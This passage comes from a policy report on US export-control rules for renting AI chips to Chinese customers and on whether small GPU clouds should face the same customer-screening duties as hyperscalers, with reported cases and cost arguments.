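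INF Tech's current access is also unclear. Indosat would need a license to keep renting it all 2,304 chips after the grace period. Without one, Indosat could offer INF Tech at most 333 chips, about 14 percent of the cluster, and only if Indosat had no other restricted customers. Indosat now also backs a much larger venture, Zankore, an AI infrastructure company that borrowed up to $3.1 billion in September 2026, according to Mayer Brown (2026), the law firm that advised the lenders. Zankore is not American, so it too now needs a license for any chips it brings into Indonesia.

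Other lenders have slowed down. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) cites a November 25 Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion for projects serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. Reportedly, none of the deals had been canceled. Nvidia also told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). Such a suspension affects all of those partners' customers, including those that no rule restricts.

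The rule probably doesn't affect Oracle's US rentals, since it appears not to cover chips already in American data centers. ByteDance's need for the rentals may also have changed, because it gave up control of TikTok's US operations to a group of investors in January 2026.

### Refusals and the best-known neoclouds

CoreWeave, Lambda, Crusoe and Nebius are not the provider in any of these cases, and none of the reports describes any of them turning away a Chinese customer. MEXC mentions CoreWeave and Nebius only as examples of neoclouds.

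Rental contracts are usually confidential, so the four may have Chinese customers that have not been reported, though there is no basis for assuming that they have many. CoreWeave has had little spare capacity, and its known large contracts are with American companies, so it may rarely have had to decide whether to accept a Chinese customer.

Refusals rarely become news because neither the provider nor the customer gains from publicity. A rejected customer can try other providers, so reporters are much more likely to learn about the one that accepted it than about any that had refused.

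The closest case to a public refusal involved a landlord, the Malaysian developer Exsim, which ended a data center contract with Aperia Cloud Services in March 2025, according to KrASIA's *Asia's AI data center financing gets complicated*. Singapore had charged two Aperia executives with misleading server suppliers about the end users. If the charges are true, the cloud company knowingly hid this information from its suppliers. Exsim acted after the charges became public, so its decision does not show that its own checks had found anything.

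Governments and suppliers have also pushed providers away from Chinese business. In 2024, under US pressure, the Emirati AI company G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, including ByteDance, according to The Decoder. If it had kept them, it could have lost its supply of Nvidia chips and a planned $1.5 billion from Microsoft. In early November 2026, Nvidia reportedly told data center operators to limit Chinese customers to 49 percent of their business (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*). *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes cloud providers outside the United States rushing to respond.

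Nvidia's cap would have been a poor substitute for the November rule. It would have forced changes at a company that earned 73 percent of its revenue from ByteDance. But if every chip earned the same revenue, a provider with 48,000 B200s could have rented about 23,500 of them to Chinese companies and stayed within the cap. That is about 70 times the threshold BIS announced less than two weeks later.

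### How far to trust the reports

Several of these reports rely on anonymous sources for their central fact, though usually with some supporting evidence. In Barron's account of the Datasection case, the weakest part is the customer's identity. One person identified Tencent after learning of the connection through business dealings in Japan, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*. However, the Financial Times cited several people, and Tencent defended its use of cloud services without denying that it used Datasection's. Lau's later admission makes it more likely that Tencent relied on rented chips abroad, but does not confirm which provider supplied them.

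Company registry documents support Aolani's reported ownership, and the company disclosed the value of its hardware, but the size of the new cluster comes from unnamed people describing a plan. The Indosat report is stronger because it describes machines already in place and includes on-the-record answers from both companies, although Sinha did not confirm the customer by name.

The number of articles about a case is a poor measure of how well reporters have established it. Tom's Hardware and PC Gamer both drew on the Journal's investigation of INF Tech, and Tan cites it too. They add commentary but no independent confirmation. Repetition can also introduce errors, as it did with the 15,000 B200s in Japan.

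A larger problem is that nobody has published how many Chinese companies applied to neoclouds, hyperscalers and regional providers, how many each group accepted, or how many GPUs those companies rented. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, writes that Chinese firms dominate the rental market in Southeast Asia. If so, a cloud there with a Chinese anchor tenant may be typical of its market, and its customer list is weak evidence that it screens less carefully than a cloud in Virginia.

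Rentals to large customers are also more likely to become news. A neocloud renting 10,000 GPUs to ByteDance is an obvious story, but a hyperscaler could rent the same number to 2,000 Chinese companies, five GPUs each, without any single rental attracting a reporter.

Press attention also differs by region. Southeast Asia was already under scrutiny over smuggling when the Megaspeed case brought much more. Reporters had good reason to look into Megaspeed's customers and less reason to examine a little-known rental in Ohio.

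Tan finds solid evidence that Chinese companies use clouds in third countries but says information about their rentals inside the United States is much more limited. He suspects they prefer to rent elsewhere because US authorities can collect intelligence more easily on US soil. That could explain why they would rent less in the United States, but it would be hard to tell whether they do or whether rentals there are just reported less often.

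Even within Southeast Asia, the evidence does not clearly show that hyperscalers serve fewer Chinese customers than small clouds do. Tan puts the hyperscalers' investment in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand at more than $21 billion and expects much of the region's computing power to serve Chinese customers, but he does not estimate how much of that demand goes to the hyperscalers' own data centers. Without that estimate, the prominence of Aolani and Indosat in the news is not enough to establish a difference.

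## Arguments over whether small clouds should face the same duties as large ones

The November rule applies to a 20-person GPU cloud as well as to Amazon, but it requires a license only for large rentals to certain customers. No US law requires every cloud to run a know-your-customer (KYC) program, as banks must. Egan and Heim (2023) made an influential early proposal for cloud KYC in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted providers to verify their largest customers and those customers' owners, keep records, and report high-risk cases to the government. They expected the burden to be low, partly because the providers with the most computing power were rich companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The growth of neoclouds has weakened that assumption.

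The case for giving small clouds the same duties as large ones depends on four premises:

1. Restricted customers will go to whichever provider checks least.
2. Small providers have enough chips for this to matter.
3. They will not check enough unless the law makes them.
4. A legal duty would change what they do.

### Would restricted customers look for lax providers?

A large customer considers more than screening when it chooses a provider. It needs thousands of chips on one fast network at a reasonable price, and few providers have that many to spare. ByteDance reportedly rented from Oracle as well as from small specialists, and the law allowed both, so its choices are weak evidence of which provider screened least.

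Customers have more reason to avoid scrutiny now that BIS can refuse a license for a large rental, and banking history suggests that some will try. Egan and Heim recount that when US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split their money across several accounts or days, a practice known as structuring. A GPU customer could similarly split a large rental across several clouds. The premise holds even if only a few restricted customers do this, provided they want a lot of chips.

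### Do small clouds have enough chips?

Some small clouds, such as a regional provider with only 500 H100s, clearly have too little compute to matter much. Individual rentals may also be too small to matter much, as Tan argues about INF Tech's rental of 2,300 chips.

But a cloud can have little revenue and still have a lot of computing power. At the $2.50 an hour assumed earlier, one H100 in constant use earns about $21,900 a year. A provider with $100 million in revenue would have about 4,600 of them, six times the BIS threshold. A provider with only about $17 million in revenue would reach the threshold.

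Small clusters may also become more useful to Chinese developers. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese labs may respond to the November rule by training models in China and running the finished ones abroad. Running a model for customers does not require one huge cluster, so a developer could spread the work over many small clouds.

### Would they check without a duty?

Providers have commercial reasons to screen. A neocloud caught serving a restricted customer could lose its supply of chips, and its lenders may want to know who its paying customers will be. Exoscale, a much smaller company than AWS, asked about customers' headquarters before the November rule existed.

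Exoscale is a weak counterexample, though. It asked because it mistakenly believed that US law already treated remote access as an export, which suggests that a small cloud will ask when it thinks the law requires it to. Commercial pressure to screen is also weakest where screening matters most, since a provider that depends on one restricted customer may lose more by refusing it than by taking the risk.

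### Would a duty change anything?

A duty may achieve very little if nobody enforces it. Egan and Heim describe how US regulators failed to enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and compliance stayed low. BIS could have the same problem. Tan cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that BIS is already stretched thin enforcing its hardware controls. BIS would struggle to also inspect hundreds of small clouds, many of them abroad.

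The same history shows that enforcement can work without inspecting everyone. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, banks filed many more reports. Customers also became more evasive, so not every extra report meant that a criminal had been caught.

Companies reacted even faster to the November rule. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that data center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that Dell and Supermicro have told customers in Southeast Asia that they cannot ship servers already on order. The threat to chip supply has changed behavior, but it hasn't necessarily improved screening. An operator could drop every tenant it knew to be Chinese and still accept the hypothetical Singapore company because it had never identified the parent in Hangzhou.

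### The fixed-cost objection

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that small clouds should face some duty. The main argument for a lighter duty is that much of the compliance cost does not depend on a provider's size.

Suppose a KYC program costs $3 million a year: $2 million for ten employees and $1 million for ownership databases, software and outside lawyers. That is 3 percent of revenue for a provider earning $100 million, but about 0.02 percent for one earning $13 billion. To recover the cost, the small provider would have to raise the price of a $2.50 GPU-hour by 7.5 cents, and the large one by less than a tenth of a cent. If the small provider's profit were 10 percent of revenue and it could not raise its prices, the program would take 30 percent of that profit.

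A small cloud needs only part of a large one's program, although the example assumes it needs the whole program. Both need someone who understands export law, but the provider with 4,600 H100s can have at most six customers that each rent enough to cross the BIS threshold. At $50,000 per investigation, the figure used earlier, checking all six would cost $300,000, or 0.3 percent of revenue. The provider would also need to learn enough about its smaller customers to know whether their rentals added up to the threshold. The fixed-cost objection is therefore much stronger against a full banking-style program than against a duty to investigate large customers. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022, which gives some idea of how expensive the banking model can be.

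Rules can also favor large companies through their exemptions. In 2025 SemiAnalysis argued that the AI Diffusion Rule was designed to benefit Google, Microsoft and Amazon at the expense of foreign providers and neoclouds in many countries. The November rule exempts American companies of any size, but a small Malaysian cloud has to pay for license applications as well as customer screening.

### Positions in industry and Congress

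Some large cloud companies have supported KYC. Microsoft called for it in 2023, before Egan and Heim published their proposal. Microsoft may well have been sincere, but it could afford the cost far more easily than a new competitor.

Industry objections have focused on the work of tracing owners. Axios' *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies* (2025) covered the BIS rule that extended the Entity List to companies majority-owned by listed parties. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, which lobbies for tech companies, warned of American firms being "tied up chasing ownership records". A senior vice president at Exiger, which sells software for investigating suppliers and their owners, said the rule gave companies the clarity they needed. Both men had a business interest in the rule, and neither gave Axios a cost figure that would resolve their disagreement. The rule was not about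 cloud rentals, but section 744.24 requires much the same research.

Members of Congress have worried more about Chinese access than about provider size. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican who sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, told the House that the cloud gives China "a real tool to sidestep" export controls, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). His argument implies that small clouds need the same restrictions as large ones, because a restricted customer could use any provider left out. Tan reports that industry groups and foreign governments have resisted the bill because it would give the US government broad power over an international service.

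The Senate Banking Committee took up the issue on December 3, 2026, when it questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that Chinese developers' remote use of American chips in places like Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand "cannot be tolerated" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting profits ahead of national security and asked why the government had let him. Exempting small clouds would be hard to reconcile with Scott's position, because several of the best-known rentals in Southeast Asia involved companies much smaller than AWS.

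Nvidia has argued that broad access to American computing power keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (2026), Patel, Doug and colleagues at SemiAnalysis make a related argument against the Remote Access Security Act, but they do not oppose all controls. They say that "Biden style diffusion rules make the most sense", although SemiAnalysis had earlier criticized the diffusion rule for favoring the three hyperscalers. They may accept that disadvantage because they consider the rule better designed.

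### Duties above a threshold

A threshold based on computing power would spare clouds that are too small to matter, without exempting a small company with a large cluster. Its effect depends heavily on what is measured. BIS counts the power of the chips that restricted customers can use at one time. Egan and Heim would count the total operations a customer uses, which a provider can calculate from the chip-hours it bills. They suggested starting at the amount needed to train the leading models of 2023, such as GPT-4.

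A common estimate is that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At 40 percent of their rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, 757 H100s (just under the BIS threshold) would need about two years to do this. The provider with 4,600 H100s could do it in a little over four months, so a threshold at this level would no longer affect only the largest clouds. A customer that rented 10,000 H100s for three days would be far above the BIS threshold but would use only about 5 percent of GPT-4's total.

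The BIS measure is easier to apply when a customer signs a contract, because the provider knows how many chips it is supplying. The total is a better measure of what the customer could have trained, but the provider has to keep counting and may learn only late in the contract that the customer has exceeded the threshold. Egan and Heim wanted providers to begin KYC checks before a customer reached the threshold. They also wanted the government to review the threshold regularly, since better training methods can produce the same model with less computing.

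More recent proposals also use thresholds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would bar large providers from giving more than a set amount of computing power to any customer they had not verified, and would let regulators inspect the providers' records and usage logs. It has a different purpose, which is to help governments pause the training of advanced AI by anyone, including American companies. Tan suggests auditing customers that use more than a certain amount of computing power, and limiting BIS's license reviews to clusters large enough to train frontier models.

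No threshold solves the problem of split rentals, though, because it does not tell a small cloud what the customer is renting elsewhere.

### Shared screening services

A shared service could reduce both the cost of screening and the risk that customers split large rentals among several clouds. If 30 small clouds split the cost of the $3 million program equally, each would pay $100,000, or 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $100 million in revenue. The service would trace the Singapore company's owners once and give the result to every member the company approached. If three members each reported a 700-GPU order from a company owned by the Hangzhou group, the service could add the orders together.

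Egan and Heim wanted providers to share information, but warned that US antitrust law might restrict this because the providers compete with each other. They asked the government to publish guidance on what providers could share. A service that told members only whether an applicant needed closer review would pose less antitrust risk than one that gave each member a list of its rivals' customers and orders.

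Sharing a screening service also spreads its mistakes. If the service accepted forged ownership documents, all 30 clouds might accept the customer. If it mistook a company for a restricted one, the innocent company could be unable to rent anywhere, so it would need a quick way to appeal. Each cloud would still need someone to act on the results, because hiring a screening service would not excuse a provider that knew, or deliberately avoided learning, that a customer was restricted.

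### Checks by the chip seller

The government could instead put most of the duty on the companies that sell the chips. There are far fewer chip sellers than clouds, and a small cloud that needs chips cannot easily refuse to answer their questions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already uses this approach for some shipments. Under its January 2026 rule on chips for China, published in the Federal Register, an exporter applying for a license must list remote users who are located in China or seven other places, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. BIS has also given chip exporters a list of checks to make and warning signs that a buyer may be diverting chips.

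Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting chips to China, are a reason for caution. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments reported by ABC News. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month. The sequence suggests that the government's questions prompted the decision, though Nvidia may have had its own doubts earlier.

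Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, but that the company had followed export rules and was strengthening its safeguards, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). His prepared opening statement said that Nvidia had not knowingly sold to any company that diverted chips to China (*Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, CBS News, 2026), which could be true even if its checks were poor. When House lawmakers questioned him in private two days earlier, he denied having a role in critical vetting procedures, according to *'Willful blindness': Lawmakers accuse Huang of not taking national security seriously* (Schifrin, 2026).

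Sellers can also have conflicts of interest. Nvidia has an interest in selling chips, and *Congress scrutinizes Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia as Megaspeed restrictions raise questions* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Huang also had a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. According to the article, he resigned over it on November 12, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23. Congress is examining both the relationship and Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed.

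Sellers also cannot see who uses the chips after delivery, and they may find it easier to stop serving a whole region than to investigate each buyer. Nanos and colleagues cite a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. A halt like this protects Nvidia but hurts a Malaysian cloud with no Chinese customers, so seller checks could harm the small providers they were meant to spare.

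### The risk of a switch to Chinese chips

Tan's concern that the cost of screening could push foreign data centers toward Chinese chips is more plausible for lost revenue than for compliance spending. A provider would be unlikely to replace its Nvidia chips to avoid a 3 percent compliance bill if the alternatives were much slower or harder to program. But losing a customer that provides 73 percent of revenue, as ByteDance once did for Nscale, could be a good reason to switch. The license requirement would create that risk even if screening were free.

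The appeal of Chinese chips depends on their quality and supply. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 diffusion rule, described Huawei as at least one to two generations behind Nvidia and unable to replace it in the short term. That assessment is now old, but in May 2026 Tan still described a severe shortage of Chinese chips for export. BIS warned in 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere could violate US export rules, so a provider that switched to them might still face US pressure.

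The objection is strongest in the long term. Patel and colleagues argue that access to Nvidia chips abroad makes Chinese companies at least slightly less motivated to use domestic ones. Without that access, Chinese developers will have more reason to buy from Huawei and help it improve. Foreign clouds could buy Huawei's improved chips a few years later. Exempting small clouds from screening would do little to prevent this if BIS still refused licenses for their largest Chinese customers.

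### What the United States can see

Patel and colleagues also say that remote access lets the United States monitor Chinese labs and cut them off almost instantly. Tan says one legal basis for the monitoring is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows the government to collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad. He considers it an open question whether the intelligence is worth more than the advantage China gets from the chips.

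This is an argument against refusing Chinese customers, but not against screening them. A cloud that records who its customers are and who owns them can give investigators more information than one that requires only a payment card. Egan and Heim favored KYC partly for this reason. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese access and did not propose restricting companies outside the Entity List, because they wanted the government to learn more about Chinese use first.

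US authorities also see less at small foreign clouds than the objection assumes, because they cannot simply order a Malaysian company to hand over its records. The United States would lose more information about Chinese developers if they left AWS or CoreWeave than if they left a regional provider. The November rule might even give it more information if some customers moved to American data centers, which the rule appears not to restrict. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. They may not want to, because US intelligence agencies could monitor them more easily there.

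### Data that would settle the argument

Refusal rates by size of provider would help regulators, but they could mislead without a count of the GPUs that restricted companies rent. Suppose 1,000 restricted companies apply to hyperscalers, which refuse 90 percent, and 50 apply to small clouds, which refuse 80 percent. The hyperscalers accept 100 and the small clouds accept ten. If the companies accepted by hyperscalers rent five GPUs each and those accepted by small clouds rent 1,000 each, the hyperscalers supply 500 GPUs and the small clouds supply 10,000.

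Providers also can't count the restricted customers they fail to recognize. A cloud that never traced ownership might report no restricted applicants, which would look like a clean record. BIS could avoid this problem by sending the same test application to hyperscalers, neoclouds and regional providers from a fictitious company like the one in Singapore, with a hidden parent in China. The share of each group that found the parent would be direct evidence of whether small clouds check less. Repeating the test after a new duty took effect would show whether the duty had changed anything.

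BIS could find out whether restricted customers look for lax providers by comparing applications across clouds and seeing where companies go after a refusal. A shared screening service would collect this information routinely. BIS will also have the license applications from providers that want to keep serving existing Chinese-headquartered customers after February 17, 2027. If small clouds with known Chinese customers rarely apply, they have either dropped those customers or ignored the rule, and their chip usage could help show which.

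BIS is accepting comments on the November rule until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centers. Small clouds that want lighter duties could also report what they spend on screening, how many customers they investigate and how many GPUs those customers rent. Their actual compliance budgets would replace the invented $3 million figure.
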